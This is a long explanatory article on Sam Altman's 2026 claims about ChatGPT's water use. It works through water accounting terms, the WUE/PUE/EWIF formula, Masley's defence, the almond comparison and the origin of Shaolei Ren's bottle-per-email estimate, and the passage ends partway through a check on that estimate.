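# Sam Altman's "Totally Fake" Remark and How Much Water ChatGPT Uses

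## What Altman said, and the terms needed to test it

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on servers in data centers, which are large buildings full of computing equipment, and each query (one message from a user and the reply to it) uses a little of those servers' time. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating water. Most of the power plants that supply data centers use water too. People have argued since 2023 about how much water each query uses. Estimates from researchers and companies range from a fraction of a milliliter to about half a liter, and posts on social media claim far higher figures.

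On 20 February 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the whole complaint in a public interview in New Delhi. He had come for the India AI Impact Summit, an international conference. Anant Goenka, executive director of the Indian Express Group, interviewed him at an Express Adda, one of a series of live conversations that the newspaper The Indian Express hosts.

### The exchange

The video of the event is titled *Sam Altman Unfiltered*, and the passage on water is about 27 minutes in, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*. Altman was answering a question about ChatGPT's water needs, according to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Goenka also asked about electricity and, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development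 Draws Flak*, cited claims that one query takes as much energy as several smartphone charges.

The Indian magazine Business Today printed the fullest version of the reply. "Water is totally fake," Altman said, adding that "it used to be true." He explained, "We used to do evaporative cooling in data centers ...", but didn't finish the sentence. He gave "17 gallons of water for each query" as an example of what people read online, and called the figure "completely untrue" and "totally insane", with "no connection to reality".

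TechRadar and eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’* give nearly the same words, but the punctuation varies. TechRadar attaches "now that we don't do that" to the next sentence, about posts on the internet, while Business Today attaches it to the sentence about cooling. On either reading, Altman described evaporative cooling as a past practice.

Altman conceded that energy use is a fair concern, "not per query, but in total", because the world now uses so much AI, and he called for a quick move to nuclear, wind and solar power. He rejected the claim that a query uses as much energy as one iPhone charge, down from an earlier ten, which Business Today says people attribute to Bill Gates. He also compared the energy used to train a model with the food needed to raise a person for twenty years, and that remark drew most of the criticism afterwards.

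In September 2026 Altman repeated his argument about water with a new comparison, saying that it takes 38,000 ChatGPT queries to use as much water as one almond. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, redid the calculation and got about 11,000. Altman also said that the routine water use of a very large modern data center, for things like sinks and toilets, can be comparable to that of an ordinary office building.

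### Three claims in one answer

The February reply runs together several claims that need different evidence.

The simplest is that figures of gallons per query are false. In a June 2025 blog post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Altman had already put the average query at 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water, or about a third of a milliliter. Seventeen gallons is 200,000 times that. The 17-gallon figure may be a garbled version of 17 fluid ounces, the size of the half-liter bottle in a much-repeated earlier estimate. Disproving it would not disprove the half-liter estimate, which is still about 1,500 times Altman's figure. The serious dispute is over the range between those two. The Observer's *Sam Altman Defends A.I. Energy Use With Human Comparison, Sparking Debate* (2026) points out that Altman did not explain how he arrived at his figure, so a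 reader cannot tell whether it includes the water that power plants use.

Altman's claim about cooling concerns data centers rather than individual queries. He said that evaporative cooling was a real problem and that "we" have stopped doing it. Whether that is true depends on who "we" refers to. Gizmodo took it to mean Altman's own company, while Quiroz-Gutierrez took it to mean the data centers that power ChatGPT. The Observer understood Altman to be arguing that companies like OpenAI no longer manage such cooling directly. The difference matters because OpenAI has run ChatGPT largely on data centers that other companies own, especially Microsoft in the early years. A firm that rents its computing could truthfully report that it evaporates no water while the owners of those data centers evaporate a great deal.

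If "we" means the whole industry, the claim is false. Quiroz-Gutierrez and the Observer both cite a January 2026 report from Xylem, a water technology company, which found that 56 percent still rely on some form of evaporative cooling. Quiroz-Gutierrez applies the percentage to the number of data centers and the Observer to their capacity, which could differ considerably because a few very large sites hold much of the capacity. The claim is most worth testing if "we" means the data centers that power ChatGPT, whoever owns them, because a query uses water wherever the servers that answer it are located. Quiroz-Gutierrez states as fact that OpenAI has moved away from evaporative cooling, but the article's only support beyond Altman's own words is a single site in Abilene, Texas.

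Altman also conceded that total energy use is a fair concern, which bears on water in two ways. First, most ways of generating electricity use water, so accepting that total electricity demand is large implies accepting that some water is used to meet it. Second, Altman judged electricity by the total and dismissed the figure per query, but he did not apply that standard to water, for which he attacked a per-query figure without giving a total.

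The claims are also more independent than they sound. A query could use a trivial amount of water even in a building that evaporates water all year, because a query is a small piece of work. And a company could give up evaporative cooling everywhere and still cause a lot of water use at power plants. Going from "we don't do that" to "water is totally fake" requires assuming that only water at the data center matters. Altman did not argue for that assumption, and much of the disagreement is about it.

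### Kinds of water

"Water use" can mean at least two quantities. Withdrawal is the water that a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part of that water that the site does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Discharge is the part that the site sends to a sewer or a river, often warmer or saltier than when it arrived. Over a year, withdrawal roughly equals consumption plus discharge.

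Whether withdrawal or consumption matters more depends on the concern. Evaporated water leaves the local supply and probably falls as rain somewhere else. Discharged water is still available to users downstream, though the utility needed the pipes and treatment works to deliver it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the Abilene site, for example, will take 8 million gallons from the city to fill its cooling system, which will then recirculate the same water. That is a large one-time withdrawal, but little of it counts as consumption as long as the water stays in the pipes.

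Water use can also be direct, indirect, or embodied. Direct water is what the data center itself uses, mainly for cooling. Indirect water is what power plants use to generate the data center's electricity. Embodied water is what factories use to make the chips and other equipment. Chip plants need a lot of very pure water to rinse silicon wafers.

These are easy to mix up, as the Observer seems to have done in its coverage of Altman's remark. Citing the Xylem report, it puts AI-related water consumption "for cooling" at 23.7 cubic kilometers in 2025, which is 23.7 trillion liters. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the same report, writes that water for data centers' power generation will grow by about 18 percent, to 22.3 trillion liters a year by 2050, which implies about 19 trillion now. Chip manufacture takes about 4.1 trillion today, so those two uses already total about 23 trillion. Unless the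 two articles use different baselines, the Observer's figure covers all three kinds of water, and cooling accounts for well under a trillion liters of it.

The word "consumption" also looks doubtful. The Observer cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centers took about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, which is a little over 400 terawatt-hours. Nineteen trillion liters spread over that much electricity is about 45 liters per kilowatt-hour. Power plants on average evaporate far less than that, but many withdraw water on that scale and return nearly all of it. So the figure is probably for water withdrawn, most of which was returned rather than used up.

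### Kinds of cooling

Evaporative cooling removes heat from a building by evaporating water into the outside air. It uses little electricity, but the evaporated water is lost. Dry cooling blows outside air over a sealed coil, as in a car radiator. It evaporates no water, but its fans and chillers usually need more electricity, especially in hot weather.

"Closed loop" is the term that most often misleads. It means a sealed circuit in which the same fluid circulates, picking up heat from the servers. That heat still has to leave the building. Some sites pass it to a dry cooler and others to a tower that evaporates water, and both kinds of site can truthfully advertise a closed loop. The Observer reports that many AI developers are moving to systems that recirculate liquid, but that alone does not show whether they have stopped evaporating water.

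Peak demand is the most water a site draws in a single day. It usually comes in the hottest weather, when a site that relies on evaporation needs the most cooling and nearby residents are watering their lawns. A data center can have a high peak even if its annual water use is modest.

### The formula

Engineers describe a data center's water and electricity use with a few ratios, which let them calculate a query's water use from its energy use.

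Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, is the liters of direct water used per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the computing equipment uses. Despite the name, a lower WUE is better. A site with dry cooling can come close to zero. Operators usually report WUE as a yearly average, which smooths out seasonal differences.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to computing. Real sites have a PUE above 1 because some electricity goes to cooling and lighting or is lost in the electrical equipment.

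The energy water intensity factor, or EWIF, is the liters of water needed to generate one kilowatt-hour of electricity. It depends on the power source. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water to run, while coal and nuclear plants with evaporative cooling towers need a lot, so two identical data centers on different grids can have very different indirect water use.

Together they give the formula:

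water = IT energy × WUE + IT energy × PUE × EWIF

IT energy is the electricity the computing equipment uses for the task in question, whether one query or a year of operation. The term before the plus sign is direct water, which is IT energy times the liters the site uses per unit of IT energy. The term after it is indirect water. PUE appears only in the second term because the power plant has to supply the fans, pumps and lights as well as the servers, whereas WUE already divides the whole site's water by IT energy.

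Both parts of the formula are proportional to IT energy, so an error in the estimate of how much electricity a query uses causes a proportional error in the water estimate. An operator who replaces evaporative cooling with dry cooling lowers WUE but tends to raise PUE, so direct water use falls while indirect water use tends to rise. Whether the change saves water overall depends on the local EWIF. If a claim to have stopped evaporating water at data centers is true, the change eliminates only direct water use, the part of the formula before the plus sign.

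The formula leaves out embodied water and, because it uses averages, doesn't measure peak demand. It includes the energy used to train a model only if the analyst spreads that energy over the queries and counts it as IT energy. It gives correct answers only if WUE and EWIF both refer to consumption or both to withdrawal. Published EWIF values come in both forms, and for some power plants the two differ more than tenfold.

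### Where people disagree

Some people, including Altman and the writer Andy Masley, think that a query uses a trivial amount of water and that the public worry rests on bad numbers. The October entry in Willison (2025) quotes at length from Masley's essay *The AI water issue is fake*. Masley estimates that all data centers in the United States, which mostly do work other than AI, accounted for about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023.

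Others think a query uses a lot of water, or at least much more than the companies admit. They count power-plant water along with cooling water, and they look at long replies and sites that use a lot of water instead of the average query at a site that uses little. ISACA, a professional association for information technology, also argues that AI providers should include off-site water when they count what their products consume.

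A third group thinks water per query is the wrong thing to measure. A town with a limited water supply has to meet a data center's demand on a given August afternoon. Dividing that demand by billions of queries gives a small number, but the town still has to supply the same amount of water. ISACA's observation that many data centers are in deserts, where the dry air is better for the equipment, supports this argument.

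People disagree about whether a query uses a trivial or large amount of water partly because they start from different values for the energy of a query and for WUE. Agreeing on those values should close some of the gap. The remaining disagreement is over whether to count the water that evaporates at a power plant as part of a chatbot's use. Someone worried about peak demand could accept either answer, along with Altman's figure of a third of a milliliter per query, because their concern is how a data center sheds heat on the hottest days of the year.

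All of them have reason to want to know whether the companies that run ChatGPT have stopped evaporating water, but outsiders have trouble finding out. AI companies are fighting legislation that would make them disclose their water use, according to *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?*, a fact check for the California news site CalMatters (Becker, 2026).

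## The case that a query's water use is trivial

The case begins with Altman's June 2025 statement that the average query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.32 milliliters of water. He gave the figures in a parenthesis in "The Gentle Singularity", an essay on the future of AI. In the passage, which Willison reproduces, he compared the electricity to what an oven uses in a little over a second and the water to "roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon", or about six drops.

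In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed finally having a number from the company, since most published estimates were far higher, but listed what a reader would need to know to use it. Altman did not name the model or say whether a query means one exchange or a whole conversation. He also did not say whether the energy figure covers cooling, storage and training, whether the water figure is a global average, or whether it includes power plants. Dividing his water figure by his electricity figure gives a little under a liter per kilowatt-hour, which is a clue to what he counted but doesn't settle it. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment at the time and got no reply.

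Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the figure also predates GPT-5, and that energy use differs between tasks such as answering a question and creating an image.

Altman has an interest in this figure, which he didn't explain and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm. But even ten times the figure would be small, so the argument doesn't depend on its accuracy. Adding up all the queries shows how much room for error there is.

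### All the queries together

OpenAI's latest published count is about 2.5 billion messages a day. It dates from mid-2025, when ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 0.32 milliliters each, those messages use about 800,000 liters (210,000 gallons) of water a day, or about 77 million gallons a year.

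An almond orchard makes a fair comparison because irrigation water, like cooling water, mostly evaporates where people use it. *The California Drought*, Gleick's analysis for the water research group Pacific Institute, puts the average water use of California almonds at 44 to 48 inches a year. Seventy-seven million gallons would cover about 60 acres to that depth, so on Altman's figure, all the world's ChatGPT queries use about as much water a year as one small almond farm. The golf courses of Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, use 29 billion gallons a year according to Masley, so they use about as much water in a day as ChatGPT does in a year.

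Fair comparisons with factories are harder to make. Virginia's largest industrial water user used 36.5 billion gallons in 2023, over 400 times ChatGPT's total, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. But many factories return most of the water they take, so comparing their withdrawals with ChatGPT's consumption would make ChatGPT's share look too small.

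The message count is probably too low now. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* reports that ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI has found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after they sign up. If both changes applied in full, the daily count would be about 5.4 billion and the orchard would be about 130 acres.

A higher estimate of water per query changes the result more. Sentient's *Everyone’s Talking About ChatGPT’s Water Use* gives about 6 milliliters for an email written with ChatGPT, nearly twenty times Altman's average. If each of the 2.5 billion messages used that much, the orchard would cover 1,100 to 1,200 acres. California had about 870,000 acres of bearing almond trees in 2014, so even this larger orchard would equal only a little over 0.1 percent of that acreage.

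These totals cover only answering queries, not training. They also rely on an average from mid-2025, which may no longer fit what people ask ChatGPT to do. Long tasks in which the system searches the web, runs code and checks its own work use much more computing than a short reply, so the average applies less as these tasks become more common.

### Masley's argument

Andy Masley wrote the fullest defense of this view, mainly for people who feel guilty about using chatbots. In January 2025 he was directing a community of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) in Washington, DC. When he mentioned ChatGPT at parties, people asked whether he knew how bad it was for the climate, according to Pirate Wires (2025). Masley, a former high school physics teacher, started checking the numbers.

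For individual users, Masley compares a prompt's water use with that of everything else they do. The average American's lifestyle consumes about 1,600 liters of fresh water a day, mostly through food, manufactured goods and electricity. Masley estimates, based on Google's study of its own chatbot, that a prompt uses 2 milliliters, including water used at power plants. The daily total therefore equals 800,000 prompts. Counting only water used at the data center, about 0.3 milliliters per prompt, he puts the figure at 300,000 prompts. His own numbers give more than 5 million, so his error understates his case.

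Data centers mostly use drinking water, so household use may be a fairer comparison than the full 1,600 liters. Masley puts household use at less than 8 percent of that total, or up to about 130 liters a day, which is still roughly 400,000 prompts' worth of water at the data center.

Masley also calculates that a pair of jeans takes as much water as 5.4 million prompts, a sheet of paper as much as 2,550, and an hour on a laptop as much as 50. The laptop comparison is the most reliable because both figures include the water that power plants use. The jeans and paper comparisons are less reliable because published footprints for cotton and paper often include the rain that fell on the fields and forests, and Masley does not say whether his figures do. He is more careful with American crops, for which he counts irrigation but not rain. Sentient also leaves out rain and estimates that a kilogram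 of beef takes 925 liters, which equals about 460,000 prompts at Masley's figure of 2 milliliters per prompt.

Masley concludes that giving up chatbots to save water is a waste of effort. He thinks it makes no more sense than a cook using a dropper to remove a few milliliters from a pot to avoid boiling more water than the meal needs.

A common reply is that jeans and food are useful, while AI is useless or harmful, so any water it uses is wasted. Masley answers that someone who spends $40,000 on a pleasant activity and one cent on a worthless one won't save much by cutting the worthless one. This analogy counters the claim that skipping prompts is a good way to save water. It doesn't show that AI puts the water to good use, and it gives people who object to AI on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

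The Prindle Institute (2026), which publishes essays on ethics, distinguishes the claim that AI's water use is negligible from the claim that it is negligible compared with other uses people seem to accept. The second is weaker, since golf's larger share might only show that golf uses too much water. Masley relies on both, but his figures for individuals support the first without the comparison to golf.

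Masley estimates that all American data centers consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of water a day in 2023, including water used by power plants, and that about 50 million of those gallons were used on site. Becker cites a study with a similar on-site figure, 17 billion gallons for all of 2023, up from 5.6 billion in 2014. Masley assigns a fifth of the total to AI because AI used about a fifth of data centers' electricity. By his estimate, AI accounts for about 0.04 percent of the country's freshwater consumption, or 0.008 percent counting only on-site water. He projects that the on-site share will reach 0.08 percent by 2030, assuming that AI's water use grows tenfold, as its energy use is forecast to do.

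The percentages are rough. The assumption that water use tracks electricity use fails when a company changes its cooling system, and the 2023 data predate most of the recent construction. Masley notes on his chart that the steel figure is probably wrong, because his source mistook withdrawal for consumption, and that the mining figure also measures withdrawal. Data centers therefore look smaller than they should beside those two industries. The comparison with total national consumption avoids this problem, and AI's on-site share in 2030 would reach one percent only if the estimate were more than ten times too low.

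Masley accepts that a data center can strain a local water system, as any large industrial building can, but he says he has found only one place, Newton County in Georgia, where data centers seem to have contributed to higher water costs. Even there, the other large users include a drug factory and a car plant. He estimates that data centers account for 0.12 percent of Maricopa County's water use and golf courses for 3.8 percent, and that data centers bring in about 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon. These are annual figures and do not measure peak demand. Masley sees local shortages as a planning problem for utilities and city officials, and thinks a person typing a prompt bears no special blame for them.

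He makes a similar argument about drinking water. Treating fresh water to make it drinkable usually costs around a dollar per thousand gallons, so treating all the on-site water that AI might use in 2030, about 100 million gallons a day, would cost roughly $100,000 a day. He argues that a large new customer helps pay for the treatment plant where raw water is plentiful. He concedes that data centers compete with other users where it is scarce, though he expects those users to be mainly other businesses.

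Masley's work appeals partly because he has found real errors on the other side. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* describes how he showed that a water figure in Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI* was a thousand times too high. The same essay criticizes the AI industry for other things, so a person can consider a query's water use trivial without admiring the companies. In the July podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, Bateman and Masley (2026) apply the same view to data centers generally.

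### The almond comparison

Altman said on 1 September 2026, in the first episode of the journalist Alex Heath's *Sources* podcast, that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as one California almond. He was answering a claim he had seen online that one query uses as much water as a six-hour shower. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water* has the fullest quotation. Altman warned that he was speaking from memory and that "it might be wrong, but it's close". He described the figure as "total true water accounting, not just what's running in one data center".

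The water use the claim implies for a single query depends on how much water an almond needs, and published figures differ about threefold. Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* gives the most widely cited figure, 1.1 gallons of irrigation water, as well as a footprint of about 12 liters (3.2 gallons) that includes rainfall and pollution. Gleick's figure is 1.6 to 1.7 gallons.

| Water per almond | What it counts | Water per query, if 38,000 queries equal one almond | Queries per almond, at Altman's 2025 figure |
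|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 gallons | Irrigation | 0.11 mL | about 13,000 |
| 1.6 to 1.7 gallons | Irrigation (Gleick) | 0.16 to 0.17 mL | 19,000 to 20,000 |
| 3.2 gallons | Irrigation, rain and pollution dilution | 0.32 mL | about 38,000 |

Only the largest almond figure fits what Altman had said before. Dividing 3.2 gallons by his 0.000085 gallons gives 37,600, which rounds to 38,000. He has not explained where the number came from, so this is an inference, but the match is close enough to make it likely that someone simply divided one published figure by the other. (The Free Press Journal's result of 11,000 queries, which Tom's Guide also gets, would need an almond that takes slightly less than a gallon.)

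If the inference is right, the almond claim adds no new information about ChatGPT, because it repeats a figure that was already more than a year old. It also compares that figure with an almond footprint that counts more kinds of water. A chart from the Almond Board of California (2022), the growers' industry body, divides an almond's water footprint into green, blue and grey. Green water is rain that the orchard uses, and blue water is irrigation. Grey water is the calculated volume needed to dilute the orchard's pollution to an acceptable level, which nobody pumps or drinks. A query's 0.32 milliliters presumably includes neither rain nor dilution water, so counting both for the almond roughly triples the number of queries per almond.

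Smaller choices also affect the result. The two studies behind the Almond Board's chart assume 28 and 23 almonds to the ounce, which changes the water per almond by about a fifth even if the water per pound is the same. The Almond Board of California's *Water footprint plus almonds* (2020) argues that the water also grows hulls for dairy feed, shells for livestock bedding and wood that power plants burn for electricity. The board has an interest in a small footprint, but it is right that attributing all the water to the nut makes the nut's footprint look larger.

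PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, rated the claim Mostly False, according to Van Zandt (2026), in *MBFC’s Daily Vetted Fact Checks for 09/09/2026*. It found that Altman had combined a low, unverified estimate for ChatGPT with a high one for almonds, and that 1,000 to 10,000 prompts per almond was a closer estimate. Becker's fact check did not offer a better number. Shaolei Ren, a professor at the University of California, Riverside who studies AI's water use, told Becker that the answer depends on too many things, including the site, weather, cooling system and prompt length. Michael Kiparsky, who directs a water institute at the University of California, Berkeley, said no published data exist for California. Becker adds that farms typically irrigate with untreated water, while data centers often use treated drinking water.

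Altman's broader point holds even under PolitiFact's range of 1,000 to 10,000 prompts per almond. At 1.1 gallons of irrigation per almond, each prompt would use 0.4 to 4 milliliters, less than a teaspoon. A dozen almonds would then take as much water as at least 12,000 prompts, or 20 a day for more than a year and a half. Altman had remarked that nobody feels guilty about eating a dozen almonds, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman puts ChatGPT’s water use at 38,000 queries per California almond* (2026). The most common objection online was that an almond is food. That objection is about the worth of AI, and Masley's point about the one-cent cost applies to it. Tom's Guide thought Altman's figure was defensible as an order of magnitude for a simple query on the newest hardware, but that it probably left out power plants, despite his talk of total accounting.

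### The office comparison

Ren and Kiparsky's complaint about missing data applies equally to Altman's comparison of a very large modern data center with an office building, but that comparison can be partly tested in Virginia. Northern Virginia is the world's largest data center market, and JLARC obtained water utility records for most of the state's data centers.

JLARC found that most of the data centers it studied used about as much water as an average large office building or less, with such a building using 6.7 million gallons a year. Some used less than a typical household. So what Altman described was already common in 2023.

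Eleven buildings were large exceptions, each using more than 50 million gallons that year. One used 243 million, as much as 36 large offices and about three times what Altman's figure implies for all of ChatGPT's queries. Together the 11 accounted for at least a third of the 2.1 billion gallons that the industry used in Virginia. JLARC attributes the variation to size, the density of the computing equipment and the cooling system. It also counted by building, while a very large data center today is often a campus of several buildings. Its figures are therefore better evidence about the typical building in 2023 than about the largest AI sites of 2026.

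The office comparison is also hard to reconcile with Altman's figures for a query. At 0.34 watt-hours each, 2.5 billion queries a day need about 35 megawatts on average, a small part of what the largest new data centers can supply. Yet at 0.32 milliliters each, those queries use as much water in a year as 11 or 12 large offices. If one very large site uses no more water than a single office, most of the 0.32 milliliters must be used at power plants or at older data centers that evaporated water.

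JLARC notes that modern data centers use substantially more energy than other commercial or industrial operations, so an office building is also a poor comparison for a data center once you count indirect water use, such as the water used to generate electricity.

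## The case for a bottle of water per reply, and its revision

Most of the large figures for ChatGPT's water use go back to one researcher, Shaolei Ren, the Riverside professor whom Becker consulted about almonds. Ren and his co-authors published an estimate for an early model in 2023, and in 2024 he gave the Washington Post a far higher one for a later model. People remember both as "a bottle of water", though the first was a bottle for dozens of replies and the second was a bottle for one short email. Ren now says that the second estimate does not describe today's ChatGPT.

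### Ten to fifty replies to a bottle

The earlier estimate comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2025. Ren is the corresponding author. The group chose GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT, because it ran in Microsoft's data centers and Microsoft publishes PUE and WUE by location.

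Li and colleagues based their energy estimate on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which put the electricity for generating 100 pages of text at about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or 4 watt-hours a page. They assumed the same 4 watt-hours for one medium-sized request, with up to about 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. That output is less than a page, but OpenAI's figure probably covered only the graphics chips while they were producing text, so the extra energy was to account for reading the prompt and running the rest of the server.

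For the United States on average they used a WUE of 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.17 and an EWIF of 3.142. The formula then gives:

on site: 0.004 kWh × 0.55 = 2.2 mL

at power plants: 0.004 kWh × 1.17 × 3.142 = 14.7 mL

The total is 16.9 milliliters per reply, or about 30 replies to a half-liter bottle. It varies by location, from 7.1 milliliters in Ireland, where the bottle lasts for 70 replies, to 47.5 in Washington State, where it lasts for about 10. The range of 10 to 50 replies in the paper's introduction covers most of the places in between.

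On the American average, 87 percent of this water evaporates at power plants, so the result depends heavily on whether they are included. Li and colleagues defend including them by comparison with carbon accounting, in which companies are already held responsible for emissions from the electricity they buy. They add that power plants are among the largest users of water in many countries. They also point out that an operator who switched to dry cooling and counted only on-site water could report a saving while total water use went up. Meta already reports its off-site water, at 3.7 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Li and colleagues chose a lower figure than Meta's, and lower than the 4.35 in a 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory.

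Press coverage in 2023 implied anything from 10 to 100 milliliters of water per reply. Neowin's *ChatGPT 'drinks' half a litre of water for every 20 prompts* gave a range of 20 to 50 prompts per half liter. Tom's Hardware's *Just Five ChatGPT Queries Can Use 16oz of Water, Say Researchers* gave as few as five at Microsoft's data center in Iowa. The current version of the paper gives 33 for that location.

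Ren thought at the time that the true figure was higher. The paper cites Microsoft researchers who measured about 10 watt-hours for a medium-sized request on Llama-3-70B, an open model much smaller than GPT-3, and about 16 on Falcon-180B, which is about GPT-3's size. In late 2024 Asia Financial quoted Ren as saying that GPT-3's energy use, and so its water use, would be at least four times what his group had assumed. Four times that assumption would be about 68 milliliters per reply, or seven replies to a bottle. These figures exclude embodied water, for which the group found too little public data. In an interview for The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023), Ren offered no calculation of embodied water, but his "gut feeling" was that it would multiply the total by ten or more.

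### The 519-milliliter email

The claim that a single reply uses a whole bottle of water dates from 18 September 2024, when the Washington Post published *A Bottle of Water Per Email* by Verma and Tan. Working with Ren's group, the reporters estimated that ChatGPT needs 519 milliliters of water and 0.14 kilowatt-hours (140 watt-hours) of electricity to write a 100-word email with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They warned that the exact burden is "nearly impossible to quantify". They also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson on the company's efforts at efficiency, but the statement included no figure to compare with Ren's.

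In their note on method, the reporters say that Ren calculated the figures for an average American data center, and they refer readers to *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* for the details. The paper explains the water factors but gives no energy figure for GPT-4, saying only that later models "could consume substantially more energy and water than GPT-3". The note also omits this energy figure, which readers would need to check the result.

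Readers can work out that number from the results, because the Washington Post (2024) also gave figures for four states that appear in the research paper's table.

| Location | GPT-3 request (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4 email (Washington Post) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 7.6 mL | 235 mL | 31.0 |
| Illinois | 15.0 mL | 464 mL | 30.9 |
| U.S. average | 16.9 mL | 519 mL | 30.7 |
| Arizona | 29.9 mL | 925 mL | 30.9 |
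| Washington State | 47.5 mL | 1,468 mL | 30.9 |

The ratio is nearly constant, so Ren almost certainly kept the paper's water factors and changed only the energy. Thirty-one times 4 watt-hours is about 124 watt-hours at the servers. Adding 17 percent for cooling and other overhead gives about 145, which matches the Post's 0.14 kilowatt-hours if that figure is for the whole building. The claim that a GPT-4 email took a bottle of water therefore depends on whether it used about 140 watt-hours.

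Even if it did, only about 68 of the 519 milliliters would have evaporated at the data center. The article's text describes cooling towers and doesn't mention water at power plants. Masley grants that the full article, including its graphics, made the off-site share clear, but he thinks many people who saw only the opening graphic thought the data center itself used the whole bottle.

The figure spread within days. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) described it as slightly more than a 16.9-ounce bottle, and Fortune (2024) reported it as the amount ChatGPT consumes to write an email, without giving a range. According to Sentient, the Guardian and Forbes also repeated it. By then few readers could have known that the estimate applied to one model at an average site and relied on an energy figure that nobody had explained.

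### Where the 140 watt-hours came from

In *I might have found the specific way*, Masley tried to reconstruct the calculation from Ren's other statements. On the podcast *Policy for the Planet*, Ren explained that researchers knew the energy use of only some small open models and had to extrapolate to larger ones. He said people commonly believed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). From this, he estimated that writing two emails with GPT-4 could use as much energy as driving a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. Masley puts that mile at about 273 watt-hours, or about 137 per email.

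In the same interview, Ren used Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, as an example. His team later estimated that it uses 17 watt-hours to write 500 words, or 5.1 watt-hours for a 150-word email. GPT-4 would have about 26 times as many parameters, and 26 times 5.1 is about 133 watt-hours. Masley concludes that Ren scaled the energy up in proportion to model size.

If so, the biggest identifiable mistake was to assume that GPT-4 uses all its parameters for each piece of text it produces. According to a leak that the research firm SemiAnalysis described in July 2023, GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, in this case about 280 billion. That is four times as many as Llama-3-70B has, so the scaling would have overstated the energy about sixfold. OpenAI has never confirmed the design.

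Masley's other large correction is to the measurements on the small model. Microsoft researchers wrote a year later that such tests could overstate the energy use of real services by 4 to 20 times, because the tests leave out ways that commercial operators save energy. Two smaller corrections, of about 1.5 times each, account for how energy grows with reply length and whether the email had 100 or 150 words. Multiplying all four corrections, Masley calculates that the original energy estimate was 54 to 270 times too high and that the actual figure is 0.5 to 2.6 watt-hours.

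The multiplication is the weakest part of the argument. Masley admits that the errors may not be independent, and the widest factor comes from a general warning about research measurements that might not fully apply to GPT-4 in 2024. He also compares his corrected on-site figure, 0.3 milliliters, with the 0.26 that Google published for its chatbot Gemini. But 0.3 is the bottom of his range, which extends to about 1.4 milliliters at the same 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour.

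Ren has since given a different account of where the number came from. He told Sentient by email that the energy figure came from EcoLogits, as of mid-2024, and the water factors from technology companies' disclosures. EcoLogits is an organization that estimates the energy and water use of AI models and offers a public calculator. If Ren took the energy figure from there, Masley's two smaller corrections may not apply, because they concern steps Ren would not have taken himself. The two larger corrections alone would still lower the figure from 140 watt-hours to between 1 and 6.

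The two accounts may be closer than they look. EcoLogits also has to estimate the energy use of models whose makers disclose little. Its calculator offers a ready-made example of a 170-token email, according to RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, and 170 of them would be about 140 words, close to the length that Masley inferred. Ren was not the only one to rely on EcoLogits. A claim from late 2024 that compared daily use of GPT-4 with a transatlantic flight came from the same calculator, according to Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy*. In an interview that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) published in July, Masley also named EcoLogits as one of the independent sources he defers to, partly because its staff are more critical of AI's resource use than he is.

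### Could GPT-4 have used that much?

Several checks don't depend on how Ren arrived at the figure, and all of them suggest it was much too high.

Masley's simplest check uses server time. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so a reply that used 140 watt-hours would occupy an entire server for 50 seconds. In practice, such a server works on many requests at once and finishes each in a few seconds.

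Another check compares the cost of the electricity with what OpenAI charged. *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025), written from public information by someone who has worked at OpenAI since 2020, notes that OpenAI charged software developers at most $10 for a million tokens of output from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. A 100-word email therefore cost them at most 0.12 cents. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.14 kilowatt-hours would cost 0.84 cents, so OpenAI would have spent at least $7 on electricity for every dollar it charged.

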